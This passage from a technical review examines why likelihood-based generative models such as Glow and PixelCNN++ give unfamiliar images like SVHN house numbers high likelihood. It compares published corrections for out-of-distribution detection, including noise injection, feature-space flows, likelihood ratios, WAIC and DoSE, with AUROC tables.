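In another experiment, Kim and Yoon used images of pure Gaussian noise as the unfamiliar set, so they tested every model on inputs of the same entropy. As the noise grew stronger, the CelebA model's AUROC rose almost as early as the SVHN model's and well before the CIFAR models'. They consider CelebA to have about the same entropy as CIFAR-10, so they conclude that entropy differences alone cannot explain the pattern and that the KL divergence also matters.

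### More noise for less familiar images

A detector cannot add noise only to unfamiliar images, because it does not know which ones they are. Kim and Yoon therefore estimate each image's familiarity with a second network, ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet. Their method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), works as follows:

1. Compute ResNet-152's features for every training image and store them.
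2. Compute the same features for the test image, and find λ, its highest cosine similarity to any stored image. A value of 1 means that the two lists of features point in the same direction.
3. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation (1 − λ)α to the test image, where α is a fixed constant.
4. Score the noisy image with the flow.

With α = 0.3, the setting used for Glow, an image with λ = 0.95 receives noise of about 4 brightness levels, and one with λ = 0.80 receives about 15. Kim and Yoon derive a second bound for this case, in which stronger noise on the unfamiliar images widens the gap in favor of the familiar ones. Their proof assumes that the noise level is independent of the image, although the method computes it from the image.

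Another variant discards the image. It still uses λ to set the noise level, but the flow receives only the noise. The table gives AUROCs for both versions with Glow, and for λ alone without a flow.

| Training images | OOD images | Likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | λ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.081 | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.094 | 0.866 | 0.934 | 0.953 |
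| CelebA | SVHN | 0.129 | 0.970 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.514 | 0.978 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.736 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.741 | 0.970 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

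The method corrects all three inversions and still separates the pairs that likelihood already separated. But λ alone does at least as well on every pair, and Kim and Yoon do not claim to improve on it.

### Where the separating information comes from

In the noise-only variant, the information that separates the two datasets comes entirely from ResNet-152. The flow receives nothing about the test image except the noise level, which depends only on λ. Measuring the noise level doesn't require the flow, since a program could recover the standard deviation to within about 1.3% by summing the squares of the 3,072 independent draws.

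Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, rather than image content, governs a flow's likelihood. The variant confirms that a flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood. It cannot show why the same flow gives clean house numbers a higher likelihood than clean photographs, because it does not measure the likelihood of either.

A control experiment tested whether the flow adds any information to λ. It drew λ at random from two overlapping bell curves instead of computing it from the images, so that λ alone had an AUROC of about 0.76. With a ResFlow trained on SVHN, adding noise according to these values and scoring the noisy images gave an AUROC of 0.816 against CIFAR-10, 0.819 against CIFAR-100 and 0.785 against CelebA. The flow therefore contributed some information. But these pairs were never inverted, and the likelihood of the clean images had already scored above 0.99 on all three, so the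 control doesn't show whether the flow would help with an inverted pair.

The choice of extractor also affects the results. For a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the AUROC was 0.977 with ResNet-50 but 0.889 with the larger ResNet-101. The method works poorly when the extractor detects little difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. With ordinary MNIST digits as the familiar images, it scored 0.618 on rotated digits and 0.703 on shifted digits, while λ alone scored 0.620 and 0.707.

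### Flows trained on learned features

Kirichenko and colleagues passed each image through EfficientNet, another classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a RealNVP on the resulting 1,792 features instead of the pixels.

| Training images | OOD images | AUROC on pixels | AUROC on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.7331 |
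| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.9998 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.0000 |

The inversion disappears for every pair, but the best-known pair, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, improves only to 0.733. The two sets of features still overlap considerably. Perhaps the features of CIFAR-10's ten kinds of animal and vehicle are spread so widely that those of many SVHN house numbers fall among them, whereas the features of faces cover a narrower region.

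Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the number of dimensions can hardly explain the improvement, since the features have 1,792 dimensions, more than half of the pixels' 3,072. A more serious complication is that EfficientNet was trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. It had already learned to keep what distinguishes kinds of object and to discard much of the rest, including fine detail that dominates the likelihood of pixels. The flow on features therefore benefited from labelled data that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 pixels does not use.

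Diffusion models show a similar improvement. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found the usual inversion with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, but not with one trained on features from a ResNet-18 classifier of CIFAR-10 images.

Density models trained on features can also separate datasets of similar complexity. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise trained diffusion models on ResNet-18 features. The AUROC was 0.869 for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 and 0.731 in the reverse direction, whereas likelihood on pixels had done little better than chance on this pair. The two datasets are similarly complex, so removing a bias towards simple images cannot explain the improvement.

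Replacing pixels with learned features is not enough by itself to detect unfamiliar images reliably. Ding and colleagues also used ImageNet as the familiar set and compared three feature extractors that learn without labels. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. DINO and its successor DINOv2 learn to give similar features to different crops of the same image. All three are transformers that output 768 features, and the same kind of diffusion model estimated the density in each case. The table gives AUROCs for two OOD sets, one of plants and animals from iNaturalist and one of close-up textures.

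| Extractor | iNaturalist | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.414 | 0.891 |
| DINO | 0.867 | 0.966 |
| DINOv2 | 0.993 | 0.933 |

MAE and DINO were both trained on the standard ImageNet collection, so the large difference between them on iNaturalist probably comes from their training tasks. MAE learns to fill in missing patches, which rewards keeping visual detail, much as likelihood training does. A nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the closest training images, also failed on the MAE features, with an AUROC of 0.480. This suggests that the problem was the features and not the density model. DINO and DINOv2 succeeded without labels, so an extractor does not need them.

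These results fit Le Lan and Dinh's argument about coordinates, but an extractor, unlike a change of coordinates, discards information. The choice of extractor therefore partly determines which differences between images can affect the likelihood.

### Flows on tables of measurements

Tables have no neighbouring pixels, and no extractor has processed them. Kirichenko and colleagues found no inversion on two particle physics tables, HEPMASS and MINIBOONE, with AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.88. After filtering, these tables had only 15 and 50 columns, respectively.

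Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, ran a much larger test on all 47 tables in ADBench, a public benchmark. They trained NICE, the additive-coupling predecessor of RealNVP, on half of the normal rows in each table and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies. They repeated this ten times, and also ran 13 other anomaly detectors for comparison.

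NICE's likelihood had the highest mean AUROC of any method, 0.858; the next best was 0.836. Each method used the settings that gave it the best average score on these same tables, so all the averages are somewhat optimistic. NICE's AUROC fell below 0.5 on only one table, *yeast*, where it was 0.465. Eight of the other 13 detectors also scored below 0.5 there, so the table seems hard for detectors in general.

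Kim and colleagues also define the failure formally by comparing a flow's AUROC with those of other detectors. A flow fails if most of the detectors beat it and the smallest lead among those that do exceeds a chosen margin. No table met this definition, but the second condition is very lenient, because one detector barely ahead of the flow is enough to keep the flow from counting as a failure. They therefore repeated the analysis using the largest lead instead of the smallest. The largest on any table was 0.166, far below the gaps of more than 0.8 that other methods achieve on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

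One proposed reason that models rarely assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs in tabular data is that tables have fewer dimensions than images. If unfamiliar inputs need slightly fewer bits per value, the total difference grows in proportion to the number of values, while random variation grows only with its square root. Suppose the difference is 0.1 bits per value, and the number of bits needed for each value varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs by their low likelihood is then 0.35 with 30 values and practically zero with 3,072.

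Having fewer dimensions would make an inversion milder in a table, but it does not explain why there is almost none, because it brings the AUROC closer to 0.5 without moving it to the other side. Anomalies in most of these tables must therefore take more bits to encode than normal rows. That may be because anomalous rows often have extreme values, while the house numbers in SVHN are smoother than the photographs they replace.

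The other proposed reason is that columns in a table are less correlated than pixels. As an indirect measure, Kim and colleagues estimated how many independent directions of variation each dataset has and divided by the number of values per data point. The ratio was at most 0.02 for four image datasets, and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four example tables. But the features of CIFAR-10 images in ADBench had about 23 directions among 512 values, a ratio of 0.045. This is much closer to the ratios for images than to those for tables, yet NICE scored 0.953 on these features. Weak correlation therefore does not seem to be necessary for likelihood to work.

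### Taking away the convolutions

The flows on features and tables also differ from the usual image flows in architecture. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the convolutions inside RealNVP with fully connected layers and split each input vector into halves instead of using a checkerboard mask. An advocate of the architecture view could attribute the improvement to the new network, especially since Schirrmeister and colleagues removed the FashionMNIST inversion with a fully connected Glow.

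An experiment by Kim and colleagues helps separate the two changes. They trained a fully connected RealNVP on images transformed by independent component analysis, a linear method that uses no pretrained network. The method describes each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, chosen so that the weights vary as independently as possible. The table gives the AUROC for different numbers of patterns.

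| Training images | OOD images | 1,024 | 512 | 256 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.292 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.178 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

The inversion persists without convolutions or a pixel grid, even with only 30 values per image, which is no more than many tabular datasets have per row. When the inputs were 1,024 principal components, the patterns with the most variance, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN was 0.126. Dropping the convolutions therefore cannot explain why RealNVP did so much better on EfficientNet's features. The two fully connected flows differed in size, but the main difference was their inputs.

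This supports the view that the inputs matter, but it does not rule out the architecture as a cause. Replacing pixels with EfficientNet features changes the data and also adds a second convolutional network, whose own training and biases shape what the flow can learn from.

Shrinking the images avoids this problem because the model can remain a convolutional Glow. Kim and colleagues reduced both the familiar and the unfamiliar images from 32 × 32 to 16 × 16 pixels and trained Glow again. The AUROC rose from 0.072 to 0.359 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.154 to 0.306 for CelebA against SVHN. At 8 × 8 pixels, the AUROC for the CelebA pair rose above 0.5. Kim and colleagues suggest that shrinking lowers the entropy of images with complex textures. Having fewer dimensions could explain part of the rise, but not an AUROC that crosses 0.5.

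## What corrected scores reveal about the cause

Researchers have also corrected the score without changing the network or the images. Each correction rests on an assumption about why unfamiliar images get high likelihood, so how well it works is evidence about that assumption. The evidence is often ambiguous, because a correction can work for a reason its designers did not have in mind.

### Subtracting a model of corrupted images

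In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) assume that an image consists of two independent parts, a background and a part specific to the training data. The log-likelihood is then the sum of a term for each part, and the term for a large, predictable background can outweigh the other. In a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, they found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's log-likelihood and its share of black pixels.

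To cancel the background, they trained a second PixelCNN++ on corrupted copies of the same images. At a rate usually between 10% and 20%, the corruption replaces pixel values with random ones, which damages shapes but preserves much of the background. Their score is

log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p is the ordinary model and p₀ the one trained on corrupted images. A low score marks an image as unusual. Both models predict background pixels about equally well, so those pixels should contribute almost nothing.

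The AUROC rose from 0.091 to 0.996 for FashionMNIST against MNIST, and from 0.095 to 0.931 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues chose the corruption rate using a third dataset, NotMNIST letters for the first pair and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs for the second, so their tuning involved some unfamiliar images, though not the ones in the test.

The correction works on SVHN even though its house numbers lack the empty black background of MNIST digits. This suggests that the subtraction removes more than background. It cancels anything that both models predict equally well, including the smoothness of a digit's interior.

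Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in DNA. They trained a recurrent network on sequences of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes that biologists discovered later. The likelihood depended heavily on the proportion of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria. Subtracting a background model raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. The likelihood was not inverted here, but the result shows that a simple statistic can dominate it even without convolutions or image data.

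The method has not transferred well to other models. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied it to Glow with a corruption rate of 15%. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC was 0.064 both with and without the correction, so the background model's scores had almost no effect on the ranking. This is possibly because a flow trained on images with so many random pixels has to spread its predictions widely at every pixel, which would make its scores nearly the same for all images. PixelCNN++ can reserve one wide component of its mixture for the random pixels and keep the others narrow.

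The correction also made detection worse where likelihood already worked. With a Glow trained on SVHN, it lowered the AUROC against CIFAR-10 from 0.990 to 0.819. *Shaken, and Stirred* reports much poorer results than Ren's with a simpler version of PixelCNN++, and concludes that the method depends on the architecture.

### Subtracting a model of general images

Schirrmeister and colleagues used the same formula but trained the second model on uncorrupted images from 80 Million Tiny Images, so that it would capture the low-level regularities that all natural images share. To save time, they made each model of familiar images by fine-tuning a copy of this general model on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. The table gives AUROCs for likelihood alone and after each of three subtractions.

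| Model and training images | OOD images | Likelihood | Minus PNG file size | Minus general Glow | Minus general PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.126 | 0.823 | 0.948 | 0.944 |
| PixelCNN++, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.748 | 0.876 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
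| PixelCNN++, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.979 | 0.768 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The file-size column shows their own test of the compressed-size score. They consider Serrà and colleagues' published figures for that score incomparable with other work, because those figures were calculated with training images as the familiar set.

Subtracting a general Glow corrects the inversion without spoiling the pairs that likelihood already separated. It is tempting to read this as proof that shared image statistics cause the inversion, but the entropy decomposition shows why almost any explanation predicts it. Let M be the model of familiar images, G the general model and Q any source of images. The average code lengths of both models for images from Q include H(Q), so subtracting one from the other gives

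average of log₂ M(x) − log₂ G(x) over Q = KL(Q, G) − KL(Q, M).

The subtraction cancels the entropy of Q. If low entropy gave house numbers their advantage, as the data view holds, that advantage disappears. If the advantage instead comes from how convolutional networks are built, both networks need few extra bits to encode house numbers, and most of the benefit cancels too. The score that remains measures how much better M encodes the images than G does. Under both views, it should be larger for the images M was trained on.

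Schirrmeister and colleagues offer one result as evidence for the role of the architecture. Subtracting a general PixelCNN++'s log-likelihood from a Glow's fails badly, with an AUROC of 0.166, and on average their results were best when both models had the same design. However, their explanation for the failure doesn't depend on a shared bias. The general PixelCNN++ encodes CIFAR photographs in far fewer bits than Glow does, and the gap is smaller for house numbers, so the subtraction penalizes the familiar photographs most.

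The opposite mismatch, subtracting a general Glow's score from a PixelCNN++'s, works as well on SVHN (0.948) as a matched pair (0.944). Some of that success may come from PixelCNN++'s larger lead over Glow on photographs, which raises the scores of the familiar images regardless of what PixelCNN++ learned from CIFAR-10 in particular.

The choice of general images also matters. In a test on brain scans, one type of magnetic resonance image was familiar and three others were OOD. Likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.533. Subtracting the log-likelihood from the Glow trained on Tiny Images raised the AUROC to 0.683, and subtracting the log-likelihood from a Glow trained on all four types of scan raised it to 0.783.

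### The coarsest part of Glow's likelihood

Glow's likelihood can be corrected without a second model, because it is already a sum over three scales:

log p(x) = c₁(x) + c₂(x) + c₃(x).

Each c contains the Gaussian term for the values that Glow sets aside at one scale and the volume term of the layers that produced them. The last scale works on a 4 × 4 grid and holds a quarter of the values. Schirrmeister and colleagues used its term, c₃, alone as the score. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, c₃ gave an AUROC of 0.929 against SVHN, compared with 0.070 for the finest scale, 0.135 for the middle one and 0.088 for the full likelihood.

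This is more direct evidence than a subtraction that the inversion arises in fine detail. The network that ranks house numbers above photographs also contains a score that ranks them correctly, and it learned that score without training on other images. The three contributions still don't identify the cause. House numbers have little fine detail to encode, which fits the data view, and convolutional layers encode fine detail well, which fits the architecture view.

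A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude, or strength, and a phase, or position. To separate detail from shape, Schirrmeister and colleagues also combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The resulting images looked much more like the ones that supplied the phases. But Glow's likelihoods for them had a correlation above 0.8 with its likelihoods for images with the same amplitudes, and below 0.05 with those for images with the same phases. The likelihood therefore depends mostly on how much variation an image contains at each scale, and much less on the position of edges, which people mainly use to recognise objects.

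### Rotated and rearranged images

*Shaken, and Stirred* corrects the likelihood of an image x with a second image instead of a second model:

log p(x) − log p(x′),

where x′ contains the same pixels as x in a different arrangement. "Stirring" adds up this difference over the seven other ways of rotating and mirroring a square image. "Shaking" cuts the image into quarters and adds up the difference over the nine arrangements in which no quarter keeps its place. The assumed cause is PixelCNN++'s reliance on nearby pixels. Both operations keep most neighbours together, so the contribution of local prediction should largely cancel, leaving what the network has learned about the layout of familiar images.

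A PixelCNN++ trained on faces gave upside-down faces lower likelihood than upright ones, because their eyes come below the mouth. Turning traffic signs upside down barely changed their likelihood, because the network had not learned how signs are laid out.

With a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, stirring reached an AUROC of about 0.95 against SVHN. Across all tests on colour images, stirring raised the average AUROC by about 57% and shaking by about 47%. These figures include a preliminary step that flags images with extremely low likelihood before any rearranging. The lowest AUROC in the 72 comparisons was about 0.82, with handwritten letters as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the OOD ones.

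Rearranging pixels in a fixed way does not change a source's entropy. If Q′ is the source of rearranged images, the average score over Q is therefore KL(Q′, M) − KL(Q, M). Entropy cancels exactly, as it does when a general model is subtracted. Any fixed bias the network has toward simple images also cancels, because the same network computes both terms. The success of stirring shows that PixelCNN++ has learned facts about CIFAR-10's layout that do not apply to house numbers, even though its total likelihood does not reveal them. Like subtracting a general model, stirring does not show whether entropy or the network's design had hidden these facts.

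The formula also predicts that stirring will fail for sources that look the same in every orientation, such as photographs taken through a microscope. For such a source Q′ equals Q, so the average stirring score of familiar images is zero.

Shaking has a different weakness, because it creates seams where the quarters meet. About 6% of the pixels in a 32 × 32 image lie just below or to the right of a seam, where the neighbouring pixels no longer predict them well. A seam through a detailed photograph may lower the likelihood more than one through a plain house number, which would improve detection even if the model had learned nothing about layout. Stirring produces no seams and works at least as well with PixelCNN++, so seams can't fully explain shaking's results with that model. With Glow, however, shaking raised the average AUROC by about 38% and stirring by only 17%.

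Glow's smaller gains from stirring are consistent with a result from Morningstar and colleagues, who tested a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 on the same kind of photographs turned upside down. The AUROC was 0.505, close to chance, so Glow's likelihood hardly depends on which way up a photograph is. Stirring can still extract some information because it compares each image with its own rotated copy, which removes the large differences in likelihood between photographs.

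### Disagreement between models

Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, blame unreliable estimates. Networks trained from different starting points should agree about familiar images, where the data constrain them, and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Their score, named after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC), penalizes disagreement:

WAIC(x) = mean of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models.

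With five Glow networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.075 for a single model to 1.000 against SVHN, and from 0.756 to 0.997 against CelebA. These results surprised Choi and colleagues, who wrote that the method should not work. In a test with simple Gaussian models, the score fell steadily with distance from the centre, so, like likelihood, it fails to mark the densest point as atypical. They suggested that likelihoods for SVHN are very sensitive to how a network is initialised and configured.

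If five networks with the same design and training images really disagreed that much, the training data could not determine the likelihood they assign to an image of a house number. That would support Kirichenko and colleagues' argument that maximum likelihood leaves the density on unfamiliar images almost unconstrained.

Other groups have not reproduced this result. Nalisnick and colleagues report that they tried and could not. Morningstar and colleagues, also using five Glow networks, got an AUROC of 0.143 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Ren and colleagues got 0.221 for FashionMNIST against MNIST with five PixelCNN++ networks. Both figures are better than those from likelihood alone, but they are below 0.5, so the ranking is still inverted.

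The formula may explain some of this disagreement, because it subtracts a squared quantity from an unsquared one. SVHN's average advantage in the original experiment was about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats. If the models all gave each photograph the same likelihood, a standard deviation between models of √2,290 ≈ 48 nats on SVHN would cancel that advantage. This is only 0.022 bits per dimension, a difference that minor variations in training could produce. If the score were computed in bits per dimension, it would subtract a variance of about 0.0005 from an advantage of 1.075, and the same five models would completely fail to detect SVHN. Given the failed replications, the perfect AUROC is weak evidence that likelihoods for house numbers generally vary much between networks.

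### Combining several statistics

Morningstar and colleagues assume that a single number discards too much information. In a flow, very different pairs of Gaussian and volume terms can add up to the same log-likelihood. If familiar images typically have terms of −5,000 and −3,000, an image with terms of −5,600 and −2,400 has the same total of −8,000, even though both of its terms are unusual.

The density of states estimator (DoSE) computes three statistics for each training image: the two terms and their sum. It fits a smoothed histogram to each statistic and scores a new image by adding the logarithms of the three histogram densities. As in the typicality test, both unusually high and unusually low values count against an image.

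DoSE's clearest gain over the typicality test was in separating CelebA faces from CIFAR-10 photographs, where AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.861. A Glow trained on CelebA gives both sets about the same total likelihood, which Nalisnick and colleagues had called a fundamental limitation. DoSE's higher score shows that the limitation applied to total likelihood but not to everything the flow computes. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DoSE reached 0.973 and the typicality test 0.870 on the same models.

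These successes show that a flow contains information that its likelihood doesn't reflect, but they don't explain why images of house numbers get high likelihood. DoSE can flag these images simply because they are unusually plain. Flagging images with small PNG files also detects them, with an AUROC of 0.923, and requires no trained network.

With the CelebA model, DoSE distinguished faces from their mirror images with an AUROC of 0.945, while likelihood alone scored 0.600. Faces are nearly symmetrical, so DoSE may have detected a difference in how the images were processed rather than the mirroring itself.

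Bergamin and colleagues combined the typicality test with a statistic based on the network's weights. Let g be the gradient of an image's log-likelihood, which records how much a small change in each weight would raise it. The score statistic is

gᵀ I⁻¹ g,

where I, the Fisher information matrix, records how large such gradients usually are. A high value means that the image pulls the weights unusually hard away from where training left them. The full matrix is too large to compute for these networks, so they kept only an estimate of its diagonal.

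The score statistic and the typicality test miss different kinds of outliers. At the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian, the gradient with respect to the mean is zero, so the score statistic misses a point there, but the typicality test flags it. Two draws with only positive coordinates can each lie at the usual distance from the centre and pass the typicality test, but the score statistic detects them because together they pull the mean in one direction.

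For each statistic, Bergamin and colleagues compute a p-value, the share of held-out familiar images with a higher value. Fisher's method combines them as

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂).

With p-values of 0.10 and 0.02, X² is 12.4. If the statistics are independent, about 1.4% of familiar images exceed that value, so the combined evidence is stronger than the evidence from either p-value alone.

For FashionMNIST against MNIST, this gave AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.95 with two PixelCNN++ networks and 0.86 and 0.88 with two Glows. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Glow did better, with about 0.86 compared with 0.68 and 0.73 for PixelCNN++. How well these statistics detect SVHN therefore depends on the network as well as the data. Using only the length of the gradient raised the PixelCNN++ score to about 0.80, but failed badly when the model was trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10.

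### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs are about equally complex, so removing an advantage for simple images should not help separate them. The table compares both tests for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | Model | AUROC against SVHN | AUROC against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Glow | 0.088 | 0.517 |
| Minus model of corrupted images | Glow | 0.064 | 0.520 |
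| Minus model of general images | Glow | 0.939 | 0.668 |
| Minus model of general images | PixelCNN++ | 0.944 | 0.635 |
| Coarsest scale only | Glow | 0.929 | 0.600 |
| WAIC, in Morningstar's test | Glow | 0.143 | 0.532 |
| DoSE | Glow | 0.973 | 0.569 |
| Fisher's method | Glow | 0.86 to 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Fisher's method | PixelCNN++ | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.56 |

Corrected scores that almost solve the SVHN problem remain close to chance on CIFAR-100. The inversion and the failure on similar photographs therefore seem to be separate problems. Correcting the inversion removes a large part of the score that is unrelated to familiarity, but what remains does little to identify CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar.

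This is not inevitable with perfect models. Suppose that one general photograph in 1,000 is of a kind that CIFAR-10's source could produce, and that the source could produce no others. Subtracting a perfect general model's log-likelihood from a perfect CIFAR-10 model's would then give every photograph of that kind a score of log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits and every other photograph a score of minus infinity. Trained models have errors that hide a difference this small. Glow uses about 3,000 bits more per CIFAR-10 image than the best published model, and although much of that error cancels in the subtraction, a remainder of a few dozen bits would be enough to hide the difference. Under these assumptions, the poor result on CIFAR-100 comes from estimation error and not from entropy, which the subtraction has already removed.

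Training on outlier images helps Glow tell CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 apart, but much more when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set. Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 Glow to give Tiny Images a lower likelihood than the general model does, which raised the AUROC against CIFAR-100 from 0.668 to 0.845. CIFAR-100 comes from Tiny Images, so the outliers in training closely resembled those in the test. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the same method raised the AUROC only from 0.528 to 0.598. Diffusion models trained on a classifier's features did better in both directions, so the photographs contain the information needed to tell the datasets apart.

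On the best-known pair, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, older corrections still perform about as well as newer detectors. Kim and Yoon's 2026 noise method reached 0.977 with Glow, practically the same as DoSE's 0.973 in 2020, and it relies on a classifier trained on labelled photographs, which DoSE does not need. Their comparison covers ten pairs but not CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the analysis of likelihood components to probabilistic circuits, which are models built from sums and products of simple distributions. Its detector compares the likelihoods of many parts of an input, averaged over a batch, with their expected averages under the model. The paper reports better detection than with the total likelihood or typicality on tables of measurements and MNIST, but it does not test colour photographs.
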